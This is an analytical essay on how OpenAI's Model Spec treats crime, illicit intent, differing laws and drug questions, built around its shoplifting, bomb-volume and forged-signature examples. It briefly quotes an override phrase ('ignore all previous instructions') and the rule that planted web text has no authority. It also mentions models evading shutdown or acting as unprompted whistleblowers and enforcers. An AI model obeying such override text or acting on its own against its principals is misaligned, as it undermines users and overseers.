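# How OpenAI's Model Spec handles requests about crime, differing laws and drug safety

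## The Model Spec and its rules on crime and drugs

The Model Spec is the public document in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how its AI models should behave. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. It covers subjects ranging from weapons of mass destruction to comic insults. Some of its rules govern what a model may explain in response to requests involving crime and drugs, what it must withhold, and how much a user's reasons count. Such rules are hard to write even for everyday requests.

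A shopkeeper might ask a model how shoplifters usually get goods past staff so she can decide which shelves to watch, but the answer would also help a thief, and the model cannot check who is asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes how the company writes and uses the document, acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or later use of an answer. Refusing all such questions would fail shopkeepers, security trainers and crime novelists, though answering every question in full would occasionally help someone steal.

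Telling a traveler whether cannabis is legal harms nobody, but the answer depends on the destination, which the traveler may not have mentioned. Canada lets adults buy cannabis in licensed shops, Singapore imprisons people for possessing it, and many American states allow it although federal law forbids it. If the traveler then asks for help buying some, the model's response also depends on which jurisdiction's law it applies.

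A person about to take a drug at a party asks how to lower the risk. Possessing the drug is probably a crime where they live, so practical advice can look like help in committing one. But a refusal may not stop them and could leave them guessing at a dose. Harm reduction is the public health term for measures that make a risky activity less dangerous without requiring the person to give it up. Bad advice is also dangerous. The Model Spec dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) lists incorrect medication dosages among its examples of a model that understands a task and gets it wrong.

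### What the document is for

The October 2025 version opens with an overview of OpenAI's aims. The rest is mostly direct instructions to "the assistant", OpenAI's name at the time for the model in its role of answering people. But OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the primary audience is human: OpenAI's staff, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers, who need a shared text to debate. Someone who gets a puzzling refusal can look up whether OpenAI intended it. The first draft had the same purpose; OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explained that the company wanted people to be able to understand and discuss the practical choices behind a model's behavior.

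OpenAI's three goals in the October 2025 overview are to release models that are useful to developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to keep its own "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational damage. OpenAI admits that these goals can conflict. Because of the third goal, some of the caution in the rules about crime may protect the company as well as the public.

The Model Spec asks models to settle those conflicts by following a ranked set of instructions rather than their own idea of the common good, even where some people would dislike the result. OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 account that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would end up deciding moral questions for everyone who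 uses them.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests whether they do. With the March 2026 account it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but their actual behavior comes from training, which can go wrong. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that its production models, the ones people actually use, "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The company repeated the point when it released a new version of the document a year later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

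The March 2026 account gives several reasons for the gap:

- OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the present, so training may not have caught up.
- Training sometimes teaches a model something that contradicts the document. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug.
- People bring situations that no training process covered.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly when a new case comes along.

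The last two seem especially likely to matter for crime and drugs, where a small change in wording can turn an innocent question into a request for help with a theft. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI wants a model to answer the shopkeeper, but weaker evidence of how a model will answer her. OpenAI also acknowledges that the public text leaves out some internal policy distinctions, though it maintains that the text is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave.

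### Authority levels

A model often has instructions from several parties at once. OpenAI may have set rules for the product, a company may have built an app on top of the model, and a user types a request into that app. OpenAI calls its system for ranking these instructions the chain of command. The October 2025 version has five authority levels, from strongest to weakest:

- Root: fixed rules that come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains. Even OpenAI's own messages to a model during a conversation cannot change them.
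- System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users, for instance by age.
- Developer: instructions from the companies and programmers who build on OpenAI's models.
- User: instructions from the person using the product.
- Guideline: defaults that give way to context, without anyone having to say so.

Some of OpenAI's defaults sit at the developer and user levels, where an explicit instruction can change them. Web pages, quoted passages and the output of software tools have no authority by default, so the model should not treat text planted in a web page as an order.

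OpenAI gives two examples of how the ranking works. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule over the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the rule against abusive language ranks below the user's request.

When OpenAI writes that root rules "cannot be overridden", it means that no instruction from anyone in the conversation can switch them off. Neither a message telling the assistant to ignore all previous instructions nor a moral appeal should affect how it reads a higher rule. The facts of a conversation still matter. If a fixed rule forbids helping with theft, a shopkeeper who explains why she is asking gives the model some reason to think that her question falls outside the rule, without overriding it. The model still has to judge whether the answer would help a thief.

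OpenAI says it creates root rules only where it thinks the broad range of developers and users needs them. Most are prohibitions. In the October 2025 wording, they steer models away from conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command. Where two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That default is easier to accept in the case of the bomb than in the case of the person at the party, where someone could also be injured if the model doesn't answer.

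### The clauses that matter here

Requests about crime and drugs turn mostly on five parts of the document. In the October 2025 version they work roughly as follows:

- Applicable laws: the assistant must not itself do anything illegal, which includes producing illegal content.
- Illicit behavior: the assistant must not help a user carry out wrongdoing, whether through instructions, practical steps or improvements to the user's own plan. OpenAI leaves "illicit" undefined and does not treat it as a synonym for "illegal".
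- Information hazards: the assistant must withhold detailed, actionable information that could enable illicit or harmful acts, whatever reason the user gives.
- Best intentions: the assistant should not presume bad motives or lecture people about lawful choices.
- Red-line principles: these are public commitments by OpenAI at the head of the document, some covering every use of its models and others only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

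OpenAI illustrates the clause on best intentions with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer supplies the plan and mentions that the industry is heavily regulated. An answer that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. Tobacco does enormous harm, so the example shows that harm alone does not put a subject off limits. The case is fairly easy, though, because selling tobacco is legal. The clause is harder to apply when the user's purpose is unclear and the same facts would also help someone commit a crime.

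The Model Spec's red-line principles have little to do with petty crime. For all uses of its models, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of AI, safeguarding people's privacy, and keeping the models from facilitating "critical and high severity harms". Its examples are violence, cyber, biological and nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance. Shoplifting and personal drug use are not among them, so more specific clauses cover those subjects. OpenAI also promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, which is relevant to questions about drugs. It encourages outside developers to follow its consumer-product commitments but does not require them to, though they are still bound by its rules for customers.

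### The Usage Policies

Those rules for customers are the Usage Policies, a separate document from the Model Spec. They govern what people may do with OpenAI's services, whereas the Model Spec describes what the model should do. They prohibit using the services for illicit activities, goods or services. OpenAI implements the Model Spec mainly by training models, whereas it monitors use of its services for breaches of the Usage Policies. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, people who break the rules or get around the safeguards may lose access or face other penalties.

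The newest addition to the policies, for example, requires services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models to get the company's review and approval, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported. An app that only uses a model in its own features does not need approval for doing so. The requirement applies to businesses and does not change how the model answers a question about shoplifting.

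A conversation can comply with one document and breach the other. For example, a thief might pose convincingly as a shopkeeper, get a general description of common shoplifting methods, and use it to steal. The model may have behaved as OpenAI intends, since nothing in the conversation gave the thief away, but the thief has still used the service for an illicit activity. OpenAI's March 2026 account says that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, and that monitoring and policy enforcement provide further protection. If the model's replies were the only safeguard, there would be a stronger case for refusing someone who claims to be a shopkeeper.

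OpenAI also notes in its Usage Policies that its rules do not replace legal requirements, professional duties or ethical obligations. For example, a traveler who carries cannabis across a border is still subject to the laws there, regardless of what OpenAI permits.

### Versions and the current text

Because OpenAI keeps rewriting the Model Spec, a quotation from it means little without a date. The main releases are these:

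- 8 May 2024: the first draft.
- 12 February 2025: the second release, which OpenAI placed in the public domain.
- 12 September 2025: OpenAI renamed the top authority level from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System". It also adopted "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as is safe and leaves out the dangerous part, in place of its earlier style of refusal.
- 27 October 2025: new guidance on mental health, emotional reliance on the model and the handling of tool outputs.
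- 18 December 2025: principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in substance misuse or dangerous activities.
- 18 August 2026: further guidance on teenagers, and on questions that rest on false premises.
- 29 October 2026: a reorganization of the whole document, and the current version in December 2026.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the updates from September 2025 to August 2026. There may also have been smaller revisions, since OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its post for the February 2025 release, that it would no longer write a blog post for every update.

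*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values around which OpenAI organized the current version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed advice on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Constantin (2026) also reported the name change in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

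The reorganization changed less than it appears to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice. The red-line principles are unchanged and the chain of command is fundamentally the same. However, in describing what root rules are for, OpenAI now puts more weight on preventing violations of applicable laws and exposure of private information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, though he adds that most of the key elements remain.

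His main complaint is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so neither a model nor a reader learns from them what OpenAI wants in a difficult case.

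## Illegal acts by the assistant and illicit acts by the user

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, had a one-sentence rule on crime. Under the heading "Comply with applicable laws", it said that the assistant should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Neither developers nor users could override this rule. A separate rule on dangerous information covered only self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and otherwise told the assistant to lean toward sharing anything that was easy to find online. Because shoplifting tips are very easy to find online, the reason for refusing them had to come from the rule on illegal activity.

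The three verbs describe different conduct. An assistant engages in illegal activity when it does the illegal thing itself. A chatbot that only writes text has few opportunities to do this, although some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, is illegal to produce. A model that can browse the web and pay for things has more, since it could buy goods with a stolen card number. Facilitating a crime means helping someone else commit it, for example by telling a thief where a shop's cameras are likely to be. Promoting a crime means urging or praising it. An assistant that tells a teenager that stealing from big chains is harmless fun promotes shoplifting, even if it doesn't explain how to do it.

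OpenAI illustrated the rule only with questions about shoplifting methods, which test the verb "facilitate". That verb also drew the main objection.

### American law on speech that helps criminals

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that refusing the would-be shoplifter has little to do with complying with the law. He wrote that in the United States, explaining in general terms how to do something illegal is protected speech by default, as long as the explanation does not direct or incite anyone to do it. He did not object to the refusal itself, because shoplifting tips look bad and violate social norms, and OpenAI had listed reflecting well on the company among its objectives. He wanted OpenAI to give that as the reason and "not pretend the law requires it".

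His objection applies more to the heading than to the sentence under it. Shoplifting tips facilitate an illegal act, so the assistant breaks OpenAI's rule by giving them, whether or not giving them is a crime. But because the rule appears under "Comply with applicable laws", readers will naturally assume the law requires the assistant to refuse.

Mowshowitz is mostly right about the law. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Listing shoplifting methods is not urging anyone to steal, let alone to do so immediately. Even a pamphlet praising shoplifting would normally be protected under this test, so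 OpenAI's ban on promoting crime also goes well beyond what American law requires.

Brandenburg is about advocacy, but instructions can be dangerous without advocating anything. In the best-known case on that problem, Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), relatives of three people murdered in Maryland in 1993 sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The murderer had bought the book and followed many of its instructions. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar a trial of the publisher for aiding and abetting murder. But Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court also said that the First Amendment may protect a publisher who merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse the information.

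Knowing a particular person's plans can be enough to make someone criminally liable for helping them in some circumstances. A 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while knowing that they intend to use it in a federal crime of violence. Answering a general question about shoplifting is therefore probably lawful in the United States, as Mowshowitz believed, but coaching someone through a crime they have announced carries much more legal risk.

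His argument also assumes that a chatbot's answer gets the same protection as a human author's, which courts have not settled. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge said at an early stage that she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Without that protection, shoplifting tips would still be legal unless some other law forbade them, but legislators would be freer to pass one. Other countries are already stricter. In England it is an offence to do something capable of helping a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help, though it would be hard to form that belief about an anonymous question on shoplifting.

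### The split of February 2025

The second release of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 12 February 2025, separated what the assistant does from what it helps other people do. "Comply with applicable laws" kept only the ban on the assistant itself engaging in illegal activity, which includes "producing content that's illegal or directly taking illegal actions". OpenAI moved the bans on facilitating and promoting to a new clause, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", and replaced "illegal" with "illicit" there.

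If a user asks an assistant that can make payments to order opioids from an unlicensed pharmacy, the law clause applies because the assistant would be making the purchase. If the user asks only how to find such a pharmacy, the illicit-behavior clause applies instead, because the assistant would be helping the user buy the drugs. Courts cannot convict a model, so "illegal activity" by the assistant presumably means either acts that would be illegal for a person or acts that would put OpenAI, the developer or the user in breach of the law, but OpenAI does not specify which.

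Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), welcomed the narrower law clause. He thought a bare instruction to comply with the law would have been dangerous, because a law might order the assistant to lie to its users or obey a supreme leader. Anyone with power over the legal system could dictate how the model behaves, and anyone else could try to mislead it about what the law says. Legal duties would also repeatedly conflict with OpenAI's other top-level rules. He judged that OpenAI had avoided much of this by telling the assistant only to refrain from illegal actions, rather than to do whatever the law commands. A government could then get the assistant to stop doing something by outlawing it, but a law ordering chatbots to inform on dissidents would not by itself make the assistant inform. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, since failing to do what a law requires can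 also be illegal. Mowshowitz expected laws that compel AI systems to speak or act to become more common, and he left open what should happen then.

The split meets most of Mowshowitz's original objection. OpenAI moved the shoplifting examples from the law clause to the one on assuming best intentions. The assistant still refuses the same request, but OpenAI no longer presents that refusal as a matter of legal compliance. It now says that helping someone with an openly illicit purpose would implicitly endorse the behavior, which is a reason based on norms, as Mowshowitz had wanted.

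Mowshowitz published his objection in 2024, before OpenAI made the change, but the timing does not show that his objection led to it. OpenAI credited some of the February changes to pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules.

By the 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI had reworded the law clause and ranked it one level below the ban on facilitating illicit behavior, whose wording stayed the same. OpenAI's release notes for August 2026 list no change to either clause, though they mention a few small edits without describing them.

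### What counts as helping

The illicit-behavior clause applies to requests from developers as well as users, so a company cannot get around it by building an app for the purpose. OpenAI counts any "guidance, instructions, actionable steps, or improvements to user-provided plans" as facilitation. Because improvements count, the assistant should refuse to help a user who has planned an insurance fraud himself and asks only where his story is weak.

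Similarly, the Model Spec usually allows the assistant to translate or summarize text that a user pastes into a conversation, even if the assistant would not be allowed to write that text itself, because the user already has it. But the assistant must not correct instructions that someone means to use for an illicit purpose.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. The assistant should just translate it, and refusing counts as a violation. The translation would help someone trying to buy cannabis, which might well be illegal, so facilitation cannot mean everything that makes an illicit act slightly easier.

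Some harms also depend on what a user does with an answer. For example, a scammer could pose as a bank and send a million strangers the same email that a business uses to ask customers to confirm their details. OpenAI's Usage Policies forbid spamming and scamming, but OpenAI says these abuses are hard to prevent through the model's behavior, and it deals with them mainly through other parts of its system.

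Encouraging illicit behavior is a separate breach, even if the assistant gives no usable information, for example by telling an angry employee that his boss deserves to have the till emptied. An essay in favor of legalizing heroin is not encouragement, because it argues for a change in the law and does not urge anyone to take heroin. A speech urging climate protesters to block a road is harder to classify, because it is both political argument and encouragement to break the law. Whether the assistant may write it depends on whether blocking a road is illicit.

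When the assistant refuses, OpenAI lets it state neutral facts about why the behavior is illicit and what the consequences might be, and gently suggest alternatives or resources, "without being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking". For example, it could tell a would-be shoplifter that a conviction may come up in later job applications, or where to find the nearest food bank. These additions are optional, but OpenAI often prefers them to a bare refusal. In its example, a user writes, "I want to shoot someone", and the preferred reply suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. OpenAI marks a flat "I can't help with that" as having minor issues, and asking whether the user already has a gun as a violation.

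OpenAI is stricter about bare refusals when the user's underlying goal is legitimate. In another example, someone asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The assistant should decline to help with the signature and offer to help with appealing the insurer's decision, finding a patient advocate or approaching the hospital's billing department. A bare refusal here is a full violation because wanting a claim paid is legitimate, even though forging the signature would be fraud.

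### The word "illicit"

The clause depends on the word "illicit", which OpenAI does not define. It can mean forbidden by law, but people also use it for things that break a rule or a custom, as in an illicit affair. Mowshowitz noticed in 2025 that OpenAI had not written "illegal" and asked for a more precise definition. He disliked the idea of a model restricting people according to its own sense of who was "up to no good". OpenAI's Usage Policies of October 2025 include the word in a list of banned uses without explaining it, which does not narrow the meaning much. The examples attached to the clause don't narrow it much either, because they concern building a bomb and shooting someone, which are illicit on any definition.

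Many acts are illegal but widely accepted. Suppose a user lives somewhere that bans poker for money and asks for help organizing a weekly game among friends for very small stakes. If "illicit" means "illegal", the assistant should refuse, which would make it stricter about the poker law than most police officers are. Mowshowitz argues more generally that legislators usually do not design laws to be enforced to the letter. If "illicit" means something closer to wrongdoing, the assistant can help and perhaps mention the law. That seems better, and it fits OpenAI's instruction that the assistant should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it.

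Other acts are lawful but harmful. OpenAI's tobacco example shows that a legal business can do enormous damage without being illicit. In another example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The assistant should explain that company insiders may trade their own company's shares if they follow the regulator's rules, and refusing because insider trading is illegal counts as a violation. OpenAI's clause on information hazards also suggests that "illicit" does not simply mean "harmful", because it lists illicit activities separately from those that "could harm people or property".

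A married user who wants a cover story for a weekend affair is a less clear case. The affair is legal in most countries, though it may badly hurt someone, and it is illicit in the ordinary sense of the word. But if the assistant refused for that reason, it would be judging its users' private morals, and OpenAI gives little sign of wanting that.

Unjust laws are the hardest case. The Taliban bar girls in Afghanistan from school beyond the sixth grade. A woman there who secretly teaches teenage girls at home might ask for an algebra lesson plan and mention the ban. Under the May 2024 wording, the assistant would be facilitating illegal activity and should refuse, which is plainly a bad outcome. The word "illicit" leaves room to help her, on the view that teaching girls algebra is not wrong even where it is illegal. OpenAI's October 2025 statement that human rights are paramount to its mission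 supports that reading.

But the model then has to decide which laws deserve respect. Few people would object to the algebra lesson, but they would disagree about whether the model should help a protester block a road, a woman order abortion pills where abortion is banned, or a gun owner ignore a registration law. In March 2026 OpenAI argued against governing models with only an instruction to "be helpful and safe", because people would then have no way to debate what a model should refuse and the model would decide for itself. Leaving "illicit" undefined creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

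Judging by OpenAI's examples, "illicit" probably means lawbreaking that most people would also consider wrong. That covers theft, forgery and bombs, but not the tobacco company, the poker game or the algebra lesson. It is unclear whether taking drugs counts, since it is often illegal but people disagree widely about whether it is wrong.

### Refusing and enforcing

Declining to help with a crime is different from trying to stop it. In September 2025 OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", which forbids the assistant from adopting goals beyond those that follow from its instructions. In the October 2025 wording, these include earning revenue for OpenAI, evading shutdown and "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI's examples of such enforcement are whistleblowing and vigilantism.

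Suppose a bookkeeper gives the assistant access to a company's email and accounts and asks it to tidy up last year's invoices. The assistant finds payments that look like bribes. It should refuse to disguise them, and it can presumably tell the bookkeeper what it has found. It must not decide on its own to email the police or a newspaper.

OpenAI expects similar restraint when the user may be the victim. In one example, a user writes that a stranger is hanging around outside their home late at night and won't leave. The assistant should tell the user to call the emergency services, but it oversteps if it announces that it is contacting the police itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the assistant should not call unprompted, but thought it should offer to call if it is able to.

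This restraint makes sense because a model often has incomplete information. The apparent bribe might be a legitimate fee, or someone might have planted a forged invoice to get a rival into trouble. With hundreds of millions of users, even a low error rate would produce many false accusations. On the other hand, a human accountant who found clear evidence of a serious crime might feel bound to report it, and if a model tells only its user, that user may be the person who committed the crime.

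In a comment on the same section, OpenAI says it uses automated monitoring to look for possible breaches of its Usage Policies. After human review, the company itself may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The company can answer for a mistaken report in a way that a model cannot.

OpenAI does not define a severe risk to public safety, but the threshold appears high enough to exclude someone who asks for shoplifting tips or admits to taking ecstasy. The ban on whistleblowing applies only to the model. It does not make conversations confidential, and OpenAI's staff may still read those that its monitoring flags.

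## The shoplifting examples and the role of stated intent

The Model Spec has included two questions about shoplifting since its first draft in May 2024. In that draft, one user asks, "What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" and the ideal reply is "I can't help with that." Another user, who runs a small shop, asks which popular methods to look out for. The ideal reply to this user is a list of common methods, and "I can't help with that" is the wrong answer.

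The shopkeeper and the would-be thief could learn much the same thing, since shopkeepers should watch for the methods that thieves use. OpenAI kept both questions when it revised the document, but in 2025 it moved them from the rule on obeying the law to the section on assuming best intentions. In the October 2025 version, the shopkeeper's question still has a full worked example, while the would-be thief's appears only in a sentence of explanation. The answer to the shopkeeper should now list methods "without detailed instructions for how to carry them out".

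The 2024 example had no such limit, because OpenAI printed only the opening words of the ideal answer. A reader could have concluded that owning a shop entitles someone to a full tutorial. The limit barely hinders the shopkeeper, because she can decide where to put a mirror or a member of staff by knowing what kinds of theft happen, without being able to carry them out well.

### Reading requests charitably

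Under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells the assistant to assume, when an instruction is ambiguous, that users mean well and generally want what an average, reasonable person would want. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it should also assume they have a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and human flourishing. If a request has one reasonable reading that fits the Model Spec and another that doesn't, the assistant should go with the first and not judge the user.

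In May 2024 OpenAI listed assuming good intent as a default behavior. By October 2025 it was a root rule, which is a little confusing because OpenAI also calls these assumptions subtle defaults that must never override instructions from higher levels, and no level is higher than root. OpenAI presumably means that a charitable reading can't override a specific prohibition, so the assistant can't supply a methamphetamine recipe even if the person asking is probably a curious chemist.

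If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, OpenAI wants the assistant to comply. The assistant should never ask about intent "for the purpose of determining whether to refuse or comply".

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter. The assistant should calculate it as (4/3)π × 1³, or about 4.2 cubic meters, and can add that explosives are dangerous. Refusing is a violation because the user has only mentioned a bomb, without suggesting that they mean to build one or asking how. Asking whether they intend to build it is also a violation.

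OpenAI doesn't explain the ban on asking, but there are good reasons for it. The question insults honest users and does little to stop dishonest ones, who can lie. Dishonest users also learn from it that the decision depends on what they say. A locksmith who doubts that a customer lives in the house can ask to see a document with the address on it, but a model usually has no way to check a user's answer.

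The ban does not cover questions that help the assistant do its job. In one of OpenAI's privacy examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal cell phone number. The assistant declines and invites the user to explain why they want to reach the mayor so that it can suggest an official channel, though no explanation would get them the number. Mowshowitz says the October 2026 version discusses ambiguous instructions at greater length, including seeking clarification as needed. That seems to be about finding out what a user wants, not checking whether they deserve an answer.

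### Showing illicit intent

In the other half of the bomb example, a user asks for help building the bomb and wants to know its volume in order to buy enough explosives. The assistant should now decline to do the same calculation. OpenAI also rejects a compromise in which the assistant says it can't help with bombs but that, if the user is just asking about spheres, the answer is 4.2 cubic meters. The user has already said what the calculation is for, so the assistant would be helping with the bomb while pretending not to know.

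OpenAI's general rule is that the assistant should refuse when users "indicate illicit intent", even if it would have given the same information in another context. A user may indicate that intent in an earlier message, for example by saying he wants to rob the corner shop before asking what time it closes. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells the assistant to lean toward treating the earlier context as relevant, using cues such as the time between messages. OpenAI wrote that advice about conflicting instructions, but it makes sense for intent as well, so the assistant shouldn't read the question about closing time on its own.

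Models that remember earlier conversations make this harder. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, describes new guidance on such context in the October 2026 version. Under that guidance, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. The guidance concerns personalization, but the distinction seems useful here too. If a user said last month that he planned to rob a shop, that is real evidence about him, while questions about balaclavas and pawnbrokers would only let the model guess at his intent.

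The question about getting away with shoplifting is less clear than the request for help with a bomb, because the user doesn't say they plan to steal anything and might be a novelist. OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse, even though a charitable reading would allow an answer. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced this question and the shopkeeper's as a case in which a different "framing" of a request changes the answer. The framing matters because a good answer to the shopkeeper helps her prevent theft, whereas a good answer to the other question helps whoever reads it steal without getting caught. The assistant can therefore object to the task even when it knows nothing about the user's purpose.

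A legitimate purpose does not make every request acceptable. The patient who wants to copy a doctor's signature has explained his purpose, which is legitimate, but he is still asking for help with forgery.

The shopkeeper's purpose changes her request from help with stealing to help with preventing theft, whereas the patient's purpose only explains why he wants to forge a signature. A sadder story, such as a sick child waiting for treatment, would be a stronger reason to help him appeal to the insurer, but it would not justify helping him with the forgery.

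### Endorsement

OpenAI gives one reason for refusing users who indicate illicit intent: helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". Similarly, a hardware store sells crowbars to anyone, but a decent clerk won't sell one to a customer who says he needs it to break into his neighbor's house. Refusing may not prevent the burglary, since the store across the street might sell him one, but the clerk avoids taking part in it.

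This explains the bomb example, which is hard to account for in terms of harm. The formula for the volume of a sphere is in school textbooks, and a person who can obtain four cubic meters of explosives is unlikely to give up for lack of it, so the refusal protects almost nobody. Still, it would be grotesque for the assistant to help cheerfully with a shopping list for a bomb. A screenshot of that help would also look terrible for OpenAI, which counts protecting its reputation among its goals.

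OpenAI's worry seems closer to complicity than to endorsement. Complicity means knowingly taking part in someone's wrongdoing, whatever one says about it. People often help with things they openly disapprove of, so if endorsement were the whole problem, the assistant could state its disapproval and then answer. OpenAI doesn't accept this in its rule on extremism. In one example there, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, and writing it is a violation even if the assistant first says that it doesn't endorse the group's views.

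Complicity depends on what the helper knows. A clerk who sells a crowbar to a burglar who doesn't mention his plan has done nothing wrong, and neither has an assistant that answers a thief who poses convincingly as a shopkeeper. The endorsement reason therefore explains why the assistant may answer the shopkeeper, but it doesn't account for the thefts that might follow. Even if half of the people who claimed to run shops were thieves, the assistant could answer them all without endorsing theft, because none would have revealed a plan to steal. The endorsement reason also depends on the user's plan being wrong, which is more debatable when the user is about to take a drug.

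### Expected harm

One could also justify the two shoplifting examples by considering what happens if the assistant gives the same reply to everyone who sends the same message. OpenAI doesn't make this argument about shoplifting, but it reasons similarly about translating or summarizing dangerous text that a user has supplied. It allows that partly because the "incremental risk" is minimal and many other tools can do the same job.

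The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 5% of the people who ask the shopkeeper's question are thieves. Of every 100 people who ask, 95 are honest and 5 are not. Let B be the average benefit of answering an honest person, and H the average harm that results from answering a thief. Answering all 100 does more good than harm if

95 × B > 5 × H

which holds as long as H is less than 19 times B. Now suppose that 80% of the people who ask for tips on getting away with shoplifting are thieves. Answering 100 of them is worthwhile only if

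20 × B > 80 × H

so H has to be less than 0.25 times B. In general, if p is the share of thieves, answering is worthwhile when H/B is less than (1 − p)/p.

These thresholds are far enough apart that the harm doesn't need to be estimated precisely. Suppose H is twice B. Answering 100 people who ask the shopkeeper's question then produces 95 units of benefit and 10 of harm, while answering 100 who ask the other question produces 20 units of benefit and 160 of harm. OpenAI's pair of answers is right for any ratio of H to B between 0.25 and 19.

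H should include only the harm that the answer adds. A thief who already knows the common methods, or would find them in a minute with a search engine, won't steal more because a chatbot repeated them. But the shopkeeper could use the search engine too, so easy availability shrinks B as well as H and may leave the ratio about the same.

Outside that range, the difference between the two questions doesn't matter. If answering a dishonest person could lead to thousands of deaths, the assistant should refuse even if only one in a million people who ask is dishonest. For a request to calculate the volume of a sphere, H is close to zero, so on this reasoning the assistant should do the calculation even for the would-be bomb maker. OpenAI's refusal in that case has to rest on the endorsement reason.

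The arithmetic also helps when OpenAI does not want the assistant to choose the innocent reading. Suppose a user writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope. They haven't mentioned suicide, and most people who buy rope have an ordinary use for it. OpenAI wants the assistant to respond with concern and suggest a crisis line, without naming a shop. Even if only one in twenty such users is at risk, saving that person's life is worth far more than giving the other 19 a quick answer about hardware stores.

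The assistant doesn't do this calculation in every conversation, because it doesn't know p, H or B, and OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide for themselves what benefits humanity. The assistant sees only one message from a stranger, so the calculation is more useful to the people who write the rules, who can look at how large numbers of people use the answers.

### False purposes

A thief can easily claim to run a shop, and the assistant can't check whether he does. If thieves learn to do this, they will make up a larger share of the people asking the shopkeeper's question, and the 5% figure will be too low.

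Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask the shopkeeper's question, 50 of them thieves, and that 100 people ask the other question, 80 of them thieves. If all 80 start posing as shopkeepers, the shopkeeper's question will come from 130 thieves and 950 honest people. The threshold falls from 19 to about 7.3. If H is twice B, answering is still clearly worthwhile, and would remain so until the number of thieves reached 475.

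Lying does more to weaken the case for refusing the blunt question. If every thief lies instead, refusing that question prevents no thefts and only inconveniences the 20 honest people who still ask it. The expected-harm reason therefore holds only if some thieves don't bother to lie. That is plausible, because some shoplifting is impulsive, and a teenager whose idle question is refused may lose interest. But it is a guess, and the endorsement reason doesn't depend on it.

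Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI gives more weight to the risk that users lie about who they are. It bans political manipulation aimed at particular people or demographic groups. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to give him relevant information and the general arguments for the other candidate, but not to tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise, it notes, anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

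Although the assistant takes the shopkeeper's word but not the father's, both get a useful answer that would also be tolerable if they were lying. The father gets arguments suitable for anyone, and the shopkeeper gets a list without instructions. Her stated purpose justifies the list, but not anything that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. The limit OpenAI added to her answer therefore protects against liars better than trying to detect them would.

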